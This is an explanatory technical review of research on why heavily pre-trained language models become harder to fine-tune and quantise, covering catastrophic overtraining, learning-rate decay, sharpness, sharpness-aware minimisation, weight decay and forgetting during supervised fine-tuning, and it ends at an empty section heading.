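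A later checkpoint could look worse merely because it was fine-tuned at the wrong learning rate. For instruction tuning, Springer and colleagues therefore tried seven rates at every checkpoint, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and kept the one that gave the best score on the fine-tuning task. That score was the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a reference model. The usual reference is GPT-4, but models this small beat it so rarely that differences between them are hard to see. The researchers instead used a fine-tuned reference model with the same architecture as the model being tested. The resulting win rates can be compared between checkpoints of one model, but not between models or datasets.

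After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the OLMo-1B model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and dropped by similar amounts on other general benchmarks. Overall, it only matched the fine-tuned 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, even though the base model had improved on every benchmark tested over the second half of pre-training.

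Fine-tuning on images gave more mixed results. The average score on five vision-language benchmarks kept rising with longer pre-training, but the fine-tuned models got worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On three other benchmarks, the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned model widened. A wider gap alone doesn't show catastrophic overtraining, which begins only when the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds the base model's extra gain. If the base model gains five points and fine-tuning removes three more than before, the fine-tuned model still scores two points higher.

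With the same fine-tuning and tests, Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-2-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may still be susceptible, because OLMo-2-7B was trained on far fewer tokens relative to its size than OLMo-1B. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for the 7-billion-parameter model, a ratio that OLMo-1B had passed before its second checkpoint in the test. Springer and colleagues put OLMo-1B's inflection point at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter, which a 7-billion-parameter model would reach at 17.5 trillion tokens. Nobody has established that tokens per parameter is the right scale for this comparison. If it is, Llama-3-8B, at 1,875, is much closer to the inflection point than OLMo-2-7B.

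### Progressive sensitivity and the U-shaped curve

Public checkpoints from the same run also differ in learning rate, which falls during training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more text. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each run had its own cosine schedule that ended at a learning rate of zero. With 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model was trained on about 4,300 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B at its last checkpoint.

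They first tested how models pre-trained on different numbers of tokens responded to noise added to their weights. The noise in each layer was proportional to the spread of that layer's weights before training, and its size was the same for every token budget. The same amount of noise did more damage to models pre-trained on more tokens, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

The perplexity of the noisy model is the perplexity of the base model plus the damage from the noise. Early in pre-training, the base model improves quickly and the damage is small, so the sum falls. Later, the base model improves only slowly while the damage keeps growing, so the sum rises. The sum forms a U when plotted against the number of pre-training tokens, with the inflection point at the bottom. With more noise, the bottom comes after fewer tokens. With little enough noise, the curve may still be falling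 at the largest token count anyone has tried.

Progressive sensitivity is related to sharpness, but it isn't quite the same. If the loss were a perfect parabola in every direction, random noise of scale s would raise it on average by

½ s² · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of curvatures and Tr(H) the sum of its diagonal entries. For very small noise this prediction was accurate. For larger noise the loss rose well above it, and the same happened along the path from a base model to its fine-tuned version. A measurement of curvature at the base model's weights can therefore understate how much damage fine-tuning will do.

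Unlike noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that suit the new task. Springer and colleagues first compared checkpoints at a fixed learning rate. The distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pre-training, so fixing the rate changed the weights of each checkpoint by roughly the same amount. As with noise, perplexity on web text rose more after longer pre-training, and the U-shaped curve appeared again at large enough learning rates. The curve sometimes appeared in the results on the fine-tuning task too.

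### What retuning the learning rate can repair

A developer would normally choose a new learning rate for each checkpoint. If a later checkpoint can learn the task with smaller steps, its weights move less, and this can offset their greater fragility. The outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes as pre-training gets longer:

- If it stays constant, both the fine-tuning task and general performance eventually get worse.
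- If it falls slowly, the task can keep improving while general performance gets worse.
- If it falls quickly, both keep improving, and there is no catastrophic overtraining.

In the controlled runs, Springer and colleagues tried up to 27 learning rates per checkpoint and chose the one that performed best on held-out data from the fine-tuning task. Even so, as pre-training lengthened, perplexity on web text eventually rose after fine-tuning on mathematics problems (GSM8K), Python code, film-review sentiment (MR) and textual entailment (RTE). Perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself eventually rose for RTE and question classification (TREC). They report neither increase for SIQA, a set of questions about social situations.

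TREC doesn't fit any of the three cases, because performance got worse on the task but apparently not on web text. The scheme is best read as a guide to the main trade-off. It still explains why the same base model can show catastrophic overtraining on one dataset but not another. Some tasks need a large change to the weights however long pre-training lasted.

These runs lasted up to four epochs, with early stopping. Early stopping didn't prevent the harm to web-text perplexity, which the stopping rule didn't take into account. A learning rate below the best one for the task sometimes delayed the inflection point or reduced the decline, but the model then learned the task less well.

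### A linear network in which weak features do harm

Springer and colleagues also reproduce the effect in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network multiplies its input by two d × d matrices, W₁ and W₂. Pre-training fits the product W₁W₂ to a target matrix by minimising the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

The target matrix breaks down into d independent patterns, or features, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d (its singular values). Earlier theoretical work showed that a network of this kind, starting from very small weights, learns the features roughly one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each feature n adds σ_n² to the loss until the network learns it, so longer pre-training always gives a better base model.

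In the balanced ideal case, the network represents a feature of strength σ as √σ in one matrix times √σ in the other. Now add independent random noise with variance γ² to every entry of both matrices. Calling the noise Z₁ and Z₂, the product becomes

(W₁ + Z₁)(W₂ + Z₂) = W₁W₂ + Z₁W₂ + W₁Z₂ + Z₁Z₂.

The noise averages to zero, so the expected loss is the original loss plus the average squared size of the last three terms. The size of Z₁Z₂ doesn't depend on what the network has learned. The average squared size of Z₁W₂ is dγ² times the sum of the squared entries of W₂. Each learned feature adds (√σ)² = σ to that sum, so learning feature n costs another dγ²σ_n. The term W₁Z₂ costs the same again. Subtracting the benefit from the cost, learning feature n changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

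(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n.

The benefit of a feature grows with the square of its strength, but the harm it does under noise grows only in proportion to its strength. Any feature weaker than 2dγ² therefore does more harm than good. This threshold is 0.5 when d = 100 and γ = 0.05. The table shows the calculation for five leading features.

| Feature | Strength | Reduction in original loss | Added cost of noise | Net change in loss |
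|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |

Features hurt from the fourth onward. If the developer expects noise of this size, it is best to stop pre-training just after the model learns the third. Halving γ to 0.025 lowers the threshold to 0.125, so all five features help. In the experiments with real language models, smaller noise likewise moved the inflection point to a larger token budget.

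### Fine-tuning the linear network, with and without a penalty

Springer and colleagues model fine-tuning by giving the network a new target matrix with the same features at different strengths. Suppose a feature had strength σ in pre-training and needs strength τ in the new task. If the network has already learned the feature, fine-tuning moves it from σ to τ. If it hasn't, the feature stays at zero, because each matrix's entry for that feature changes in proportion to the other matrix's entry, and both are zero.

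They also add a penalty on the squared distance between the fine-tuned product and the pre-trained one, with strength λ. A learned feature then ends at

(τ + λσ)/(1 + λ),

a compromise between the two tasks. Fine-tuning thus adds (τ − σ)²/(1 + λ)² to the pre-training loss for every learned feature. This quantity is never negative, so damage from fine-tuning accumulates as pre-training adds features, and that is progressive sensitivity again. Pre-training gained σ² by learning the feature in the first place. The net effect on the pre-training loss after fine-tuning is

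(τ − σ)²/(1 + λ)² − σ².

With no penalty, this is positive whenever τ is more than twice σ. Catastrophic overtraining is then inevitable if the new task depends on all the later features much more strongly than pre-training did.

For a feature with σ = 0.4 and τ = 1, fine-tuning without a penalty moves the feature to 1. The pre-training loss is then 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 higher than if the model had never learned the feature. With λ = 1, the feature stops at 0.7, and the pre-training loss is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 lower than if the model had never learned it, but the error on the new task rises from zero to 0.09. Under the theorem's assumptions, a stronger penalty moves the inflection point later but raises the error on the new task.

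Stopping fine-tuning early also keeps a model near its pre-trained weights, so a similar trade-off probably applies. A developer can protect an overtrained model by limiting how closely it fits the new data, but this also limits how well it learns the new task.

The linear network gives a reason for OLMo-1B's lower scores on ARC, but not on AlpacaEval. With no penalty, fine-tuning fits every learned feature perfectly, and the only error left on the new task comes from features the network never learned. More pre-training can then only improve performance on the new task. The theory also assumes that the two tasks share the same patterns and that the new task requires much stronger late features. Nobody has checked either assumption for a real instruction dataset.

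### How far the finding reaches

*EvoLM* (2025) contrasts catastrophic overtraining with a 2024 finding by Gadre and colleagues that heavily pre-trained models improve predictably on benchmarks, but notes that this work dealt mainly with base models, which have had no further training. Springer and colleagues cite a translation study by Isik and colleagues (2024) that did include fine-tuning and found no decline from overtraining, so the harm isn't a general rule even for fine-tuned models.

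There was also older evidence that more training can hurt. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) studied tasks on which base models get worse during pre-training, which can happen even while a model improves on most other tasks. That is a separate problem, since it arises before any fine-tuning. A closer precedent is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new tasks. Researchers had seen it mainly in reinforcement learning and in small networks trained on small datasets.

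The fall in OLMo-1B's scores is small and was measured at few checkpoints. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint to reduce the effect of chance, but each public model comes from a single pre-training run. The reported inflection point of 2.5 trillion tokens is a rough estimate, because the checkpoints on either side of it are at 2.4 and 3.1 trillion. OLMo-1B is also the only public model in their summary of real-world cases. Their controlled runs are better evidence for the mechanism, since each token budget has its own complete training run, but the largest of those models has 90 million parameters. They left reinforcement learning and pruning (the removal of weights) to future work.

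Even so, a developer of a small, heavily overtrained model has good reason to fine-tune two or three late checkpoints before settling on the last one. This takes little compute compared with pre-training, and a loss of 2 or 3% is worth avoiding if an earlier checkpoint is available.

Later studies have found related effects. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests whether small disturbances during fine-tuning lead a model to a different solution. Longer pre-training didn't consistently make language models more stable in this sense, and sometimes made them less stable. One of the models, MultiBERT, had gone through its pre-training data about 100 times, so overfitting may be the cause there, as the study suggests. That explanation is much less plausible for OLMo-1B, whose base model was still improving on every benchmark.

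The closest check is by Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU, with three random seeds and three learning rates. Ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results as pre-training got longer. They then tried a gradual switch between the two kinds of training, using the combined loss

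(1 − α) · (pre-training loss) + α · (fine-tuning loss)

and raising α steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. With this change, performance held steady or improved with longer pre-training, and the best result on TULU came from the last checkpoint. Mixing a fixed share of pre-training text into the fine-tuning data throughout also reduced the harm.

Because Patil and colleagues used the same public model, their work can't show whether a second pre-training run would behave the same way. It does show that the extra pre-training had not ruined the last OLMo-1B checkpoint, which could still give the best fine-tuned model if fine-tuning began gently enough. The method needs extra computation at the start and either the pre-training data or a good substitute, so it is easier for a model's original developer than for someone who has only downloaded the weights.

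Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, also found more forgetting in later checkpoints, but they attribute it more to learning-rate decay than to the number of tokens. If they are right, a developer may be able to keep the benefits of long pre-training by changing how the learning rate decays at the end, or by steering training away from sharp regions of the loss, as in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

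## Is the fragility caused by more data or by the learning-rate schedule?

Much of the fragility seems to come from the learning-rate schedule. The clearest evidence is that the damage from quantisation stayed nearly level over trillions of tokens of pre-training, then jumped when the developers lowered the learning rate. The amount of data probably has a smaller effect of its own, which is hard to isolate because in most training runs the learning rate falls as the token count rises.

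### Quantisation and the length of training

Quantisation is a useful test of fragility because it changes the weights without training the model further. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter and usually makes the model run faster, but it introduces a small rounding error in nearly every weight.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) responds to two studies from 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar and colleagues) and *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang and colleagues). Both studies fitted formulas in which quantisation does more damage as the number of training tokens grows relative to model size. If that held generally, small, heavily overtrained models would be the worst candidates for quantisation, and training on more data would always increase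 the damage.

To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues took hundreds of checkpoints from six public families of models, with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. They quantised each checkpoint to 3 and 4 bits, mainly with GPTQ, a common method that chooses the low-precision weights so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original. They measured the error as

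(loss after quantisation) / (loss before quantisation) − 1,

so a rise in loss from 2.00 to 2.10 is an error of 5%.

The most informative run is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then lowered it over roughly the last trillion. The quantisation error rose quickly at the start, hardly changed for the rest of the constant phase, and rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall. The loss of accuracy on 12 benchmarks followed a similar but noisier pattern. In the four OLMo 2 models, the error rose gradually during a slow cosine decay, then sharply during a short, steep decay at the end.

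Token count also poorly explains the error in SmolLM3's later stages, since each stage added tokens but the error did not always rise. Training on longer documents reduced it, a *mid-training* stage on reasoning data raised it, and fine-tuning and preference training lowered it again.

The quantisation error for Apertus 8B was large and erratic from the beginning, and the 4-bit error for Amber-7B rose sharply after a brief, unexplained spike in the loss. Both models still became harder to quantise as their learning rates fell.

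Public training runs can't fully separate the causes, because developers often change several things at once. For instance, OLMo 2's steep decay coincided with a switch to higher-quality data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens, and decayed the rate separately from several checkpoints, the first at 12 billion tokens. The decayed models all had similar 4-bit errors, although the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest. While the learning rate was constant, the error rose only slightly. Because all the decays started from the same run, the experiment shows directly that lowering the learning rate increases the error at this scale.

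They also ran a comparison like Kumar and colleagues' from 2024, using models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Under a cosine schedule, the error grew with the token budget, as it had in the earlier work. Under a comparable warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The 2024 finding therefore holds for the cosine schedule but isn't a general law about data. They object that Ouyang and colleagues took checkpoints from the middle of training runs, which confounds training length with learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues' early scaling laws had the same weakness.

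### Averaging weights instead of lowering the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate improves the base model partly by reducing the noise in its weights. Averaging recent checkpoints also reduces this noise, without lowering the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tried this on their 160-million-parameter model, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps and averaging the latest five. At full precision, the averaged models were better than the individual checkpoints but worse than models trained with learning-rate decay. After 3-bit quantisation, the averaged models had a lower loss than all the models trained with decay.

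Averaging also helped in larger models. For OLMo-1B, an average of published checkpoints performed better than the final model both before and after quantisation. The developers of the larger OLMo 2 models had averaged several versions trained on different data in the last phase, and the average lost less to quantisation than any of its components. Averaging takes little compute once the checkpoints are available.

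A higher peak learning rate also helped. The 160-million-parameter model reached a similar validation loss with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003, but quantisation degraded it less when it was trained with the higher peak. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 300 billion tokens. A developer who compared only validation loss would miss this advantage.

### The edge of stability

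The usual explanation for these results is sharpness. With learning rate η and curvature λ, each gradient-descent step multiplies the distance to the lowest point by (1 − ηλ), as in the earlier comparison with ridge regression. If ηλ is greater than 2, this multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below

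2/η.

During gradient descent, the largest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise until it reaches about this limit, 2/η, and then stay near it. Cohen and colleagues found this in 2021 and called the regime the *edge of stability*. Rofin and colleagues build on that work.

Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the limit tenfold, from about 6,700 at η = 0.0003 to about 67,000 at η = 0.00003. In a direction with curvature 10,000, the multiplier at the higher rate is 1 − 3 = −2, so each step doubles the distance from the lowest point. At the lower rate it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the weight settles. Learning-rate decay can therefore let a model settle in narrow valleys where it could not have stayed with larger steps.

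### From curvature to forgetting

A narrow valley does no harm while the weights stay put. Suppose that fine-tuning or quantisation then changes the pre-trained weights θ by Δ. If g is the slope of the pre-training loss at θ and H its matrix of curvatures, the loss after the change is approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

After long pre-training the slope is small, so the middle term nearly vanishes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Watts, Li and colleagues, defines the curvature in the direction of the change as κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move. Substituting this gives

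forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ.

If the weights move a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature κ = 40, the loss rises by 0.2. If κ is 400, the same move raises the loss by 2, and a move of only 0.032 is enough to raise it by 0.2. The earlier formula for random noise has the same form, with the average curvature over all directions in place of κ.

This argument is only suggestive for language models. The edge of stability limits the *largest* curvature, and fine-tuning may move the weights in a direction with less curvature. The limit is also only an upper bound, and the actual curvature may stay far below it, especially when a schedule takes the learning rate to zero, which sends the limit to infinity. The 2/η result applies to plain gradient descent on a fixed dataset, but language models usually train on small random batches, see most of their text once, and use variants of Adam, which adjust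 the step size to the shape of the loss. Rofin and colleagues accept that there is no definitive proof that language models behave the same way.

### Sharpness in SmolLM3 and Apertus

Measurements on public models fit the theory. Computing sharpness directly is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so Rofin and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. On a model with 14 million parameters, where sharpness could also be computed directly, the two measures followed each other closely. Sharpness grew during pre-training in all five models they studied. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, which both used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose dramatically once the rate fell.

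They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different stages of pre-training on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, SmolLM3's forgetting increased suddenly once the pre-training learning rate began to decay. Checkpoints from after that point also showed larger shifts in their internal representations during fine-tuning.

SmolLM3 had trained on about 3,300 tokens per parameter by the end of its constant learning-rate phase, more than the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's results after fine-tuning began to decline. A high ratio of tokens to parameters therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model fragile.

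Rofin and colleagues say that their evidence that learning-rate decay causes sharpness is correlational, and their one attempt at a direct test failed to show the effect. They continued training SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness should have risen in the second run, but it followed a similar course in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of dataset disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, and the decay was indeed short, at about 2 billion tokens when the original lasted hundreds of times longer. The result still counts against the theory.

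The 160-million-parameter experiment provides stronger evidence. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured curvature there too, and found that its sum over all directions stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly whenever the rate fell. They also ruled out growth in the slope of the loss, which tends to occur near the end of training, as the cause of the quantisation error. The error was almost identical when they used an optimiser that suppresses this growth.

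One result supports the idea that curvature causes the damage, though this remains unproved. At higher learning rates, quantisation moved the weights farther from their original values, yet the loss rose less. Under the forgetting formula, this can happen only if the curvature in that direction is lower.

### Training for flatness

If sharpness causes fragility, a developer should be able to reduce fragility by avoiding sharp regions, without cutting the amount of data. Watts and colleagues tested this in over 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. Their main tool was *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a method from 2021 by Foret and colleagues. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, to

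θ + ρ · g/‖g‖,

computes the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. This favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Computing two slopes per step roughly doubles the cost of training.

The controlled runs used models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. A model can forget less by learning less of the new task, so each model was fine-tuned at many learning rates and compared with others that reached the same fine-tuning loss. After 192 billion tokens of pre-training, fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter model on StarCoder, a collection of program code, raised its pre-training loss by about 0.5 if it had been pre-trained with AdamW and by about 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. The gain was smallest on the instruction dataset Tülu-3, probably because that dataset is more like the pre-training text. SAM's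 advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens.

SAM led to less forgetting than AdamW even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same *pre-training* loss. This suggests that SAM doesn't help only by learning more slowly, which would make a SAM model resemble an AdamW model stopped before it became fragile. On three of the five datasets, further pre-training with AdamW began to make the fine-tuned model worse once the base model's loss had fallen to about 3.43. With SAM, the results kept improving across all the token budgets they tried. SAM therefore has an advantage over early stopping, which avoids the fragile region only by giving up the later improvement in the base model.

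Changing the learning-rate schedule also helped, without adding computation per step. The 60-million-parameter model reached its lowest base loss with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, but it kept becoming more resistant to forgetting and quantisation as the peak rate rose to 0.003, the highest tested. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, while lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

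### A trial on a billion-parameter model

The decay phase appears to matter most, so a developer can limit SAM to that phase. If decay takes up 10% of training, this adds about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The two base models averaged 43.2 and 42.9 across ten benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less on MetaMath (a set of mathematics problems), 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports an improvement for the music dataset MusicPile in one place and none in another, so that result is omitted here.

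Under 4-bit quantisation, the average score fell to 38.9 for the AdamW model and 40.6 for the SAM model. Measured from the AdamW model's original 43.2, SAM's drop was 40% smaller. Most of this difference comes from arithmetic reasoning on the GSM8K benchmark, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. The benefit was smaller on the other nine benchmarks, where the average drops from the AdamW model's original scores were 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.9 for SAM.

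Watts and colleagues also checked whether curvature explains the improvement. Both SAM and higher peak learning rates reduced the curvature κ in the direction of fine-tuning. But the forgetting formula usually predicted a larger rise in loss than occurred, especially after long pre-training or at high fine-tuning rates, whereas Springer and colleagues had found that loss rose more than predicted. The formula is a reasonable guide to which model will forget more, but not to how much.

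### Leaving out the decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared models pre-trained with and without learning-rate decay. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, some at a constant learning rate after warmup and others with cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedules. They then fine-tuned every model on a Tülu-3 mixture and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each, so the decayed models could use smaller steps if those worked better.

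The table compares the constant-rate model with the best decaying schedule on each measure. In the rows with mid-training, the constant-rate model's learning rate stayed constant through that stage too.

| Model and training | Validation loss before SFT | Benchmark points before SFT | Benchmark points after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, pre-training only | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B, pre-training only | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
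| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards in every row. A single gain of 0.3 points would mean little, but six gains are stronger evidence. The last two rows matter most here because 2 trillion tokens is about 2,000 per parameter for the smaller model. At 8 billion parameters, the model whose rate was held constant in pre-training and lowered only in mid-training had the best score before fine-tuning, but scored 2.5 points below the constant-rate model afterwards.

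Yano and colleagues also found that learning-rate decay left the 1-billion-parameter model with two to three times the average curvature. Models with higher curvature tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.709, but they compared only seven schedules.

They recommend that developers release models trained without decay, so that others can fine-tune them. A warmup-stable-decay schedule already produces such a checkpoint, so releasing it alongside the finished model would take almost no extra work. The decayed version is still better for people who use a base model without fine-tuning it.

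### Weight decay and learning new tasks

Weight decay is a separate setting from learning-rate decay, and it also affects how well a model adapts later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with different weight decay values, fine-tuned them on a range of tasks, and measured plasticity by their scores on those tasks. The table shows which weight decay values gave the best validation loss for the base model and the best average score after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks.

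| Model design | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Best for base loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every case, the pre-training weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was above the customary 0.1 and at least as high as the value that worked best for the base model. Base loss and performance after fine-tuning conflict most clearly in the last row. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the base loss from 2.609 to 2.621, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.706, yet both models did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model trained with 0.1. Stronger weight decay was still better when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in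 pre-training, and the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning.

The base-model results at 20 tokens per parameter seem to conflict with those of Lovelace and colleagues, who found that a weight decay of 1.0 raised the loss in single-pass training. They used a fixed learning rate, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Han and colleagues offer several possible reasons why models trained with stronger weight decay fine-tuned better. A simple classifier could more easily predict the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's internal activations. The matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to became simpler, and the gap between training and validation loss narrowed. None of these changes has been isolated as the cause.

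These experiments measured how well the models learned new tasks but did not measure forgetting. A model that learns a new task more readily might also lose more of its earlier abilities, so these results, unlike SAM's, aren't evidence of reduced forgetting. There is some direct evidence that stronger weight decay makes models more robust to quantisation. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared 160-million-parameter models with similar validation losses and found smaller quantisation errors with stronger weight decay, although the learning rate had a larger effect.

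The best weight decay also fell as training got longer, from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140. Llama-3-8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, far more than either. Han and colleagues suggest that in heavily overtrained models, the lower base-model loss from weaker weight decay may outweigh the plasticity gained from stronger weight decay.

### What the token count still explains

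The learning-rate schedule can't explain Springer and colleagues' results as easily. Every model in their controlled experiments finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more fragile, so a difference in the *final* learning rate can't be the reason.

The fragility might come from the time spent at low learning rates. A cosine schedule that ends at zero spends about the last fifth of training below a tenth of its peak rate. That is 0.8 billion tokens in a run of 4 billion, and 26 billion in a run of 128 billion. Stretching the schedule over more tokens therefore gives a model far more training at low rates, where it can settle into sharper regions. In support of this, Watts and colleagues saw less forgetting with shorter decays at the same total token count, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw quantisation error grow with the token budget much more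 clearly under cosine schedules.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, the peak learning rate also changes with the token count. Watts and colleagues tuned it for each budget, and for the 60-million-parameter model it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. This is sensible for getting a good base model, but lower peak rates increase forgetting on their own, so the growing fragility of the AdamW models could come from the extra data or from the lower rates. The comparison between SAM and AdamW is unaffected because both used the same rates.

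Token count still has some effect. Quantisation error grew with the token budget in the 70-million-parameter model under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, and it rose slowly in the 160-million-parameter model even at a constant learning rate. Springer and colleagues' linear network also gives a reason to expect such an effect without any learning-rate decay, because each extra feature the network learns is another that a change in the weights can damage. If the same mechanism operates in large language models, it seems to be weak after the early part of training, since SmolLM3's quantisation error stayed nearly flat over 10 trillion tokens.

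A cleaner experiment would train models on different numbers of tokens, with the same peak learning rate and decay length, and then fine-tune them. The 160-million-parameter runs came close to this for quantisation. The evidence for fine-tuning is less direct, but it gives developers reason to try a shorter decay or a pre-decay checkpoint before cutting any training data.

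## Does longer supervised fine-tuning cost a model its general abilities?

Supervised fine-tuning often weakens some of a model's general abilities, but the loss can begin early in the run, and its size seems to depend more on the learning rate than on the number of epochs. Extra epochs also make the model reproduce more of its training examples, and make it less accurate about facts if many of the examples contain facts that were new to it. But when the training examples are long worked solutions to reasoning problems, ten or more epochs can be much better than one.

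### Why the best checkpoints differ

A developer can track four things during SFT: the score on the task, the validation loss on held-out examples of it, the share of the training text the model can reproduce, and the scores on unrelated tests. These measures seldom reach their best values at the same step. The task score often rises quickly, because the model may already have most of the knowledge it needs and only has to learn how to use it. Memorisation grows as the examples repeat. Validation loss falls until the model starts to overfit. The training loss doesn't measure unrelated abilities, so they can start to decline with the first updates.

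In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a model on chemistry questions and then on using software tools. With an aggressive learning rate, the model began to lose its chemistry ability early in the second stage, although its final tool-use score of 64% would have made the run look successful. They conclude that training for fewer epochs would not have prevented the forgetting.

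### A lower learning rate forgets less at the same training loss

Rofin and colleagues tested how the fine-tuning learning rate affects four 1-billion-parameter models: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They fine-tuned each model on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates, continuing until it overfitted. Every run lowered the model's average score on six tests of general ability. At any given training loss, scores had fallen further in the models trained with higher learning rates.

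The internal representations followed the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the main directions of a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found that at equal training loss, the angle was larger for higher learning rates. Most of the difference arose early. Over the first 100 steps, the angle grew roughly in proportion to step length, while the loss fell by less and less as steps got longer.

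A simple example shows why this favours small steps. Suppose that a step of length s rotates the representations by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so it rotates the representations by 1.11 units per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the figure is 2 units. To reach the same loss with the longer steps, the representations therefore rotate nearly twice as far, if the rotations from successive steps add up rather than cancel. A sharper base model had the same effect as a higher learning rate.

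Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pre-trained models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower fine-tuning rates caused less forgetting, though each further reduction helped less. At low rates, the number of steps was inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut required ten times as many steps. The models fine-tuned for longer therefore forgot less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer fine-tuning itself causes forgetting.

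### What a lower learning rate costs on the task

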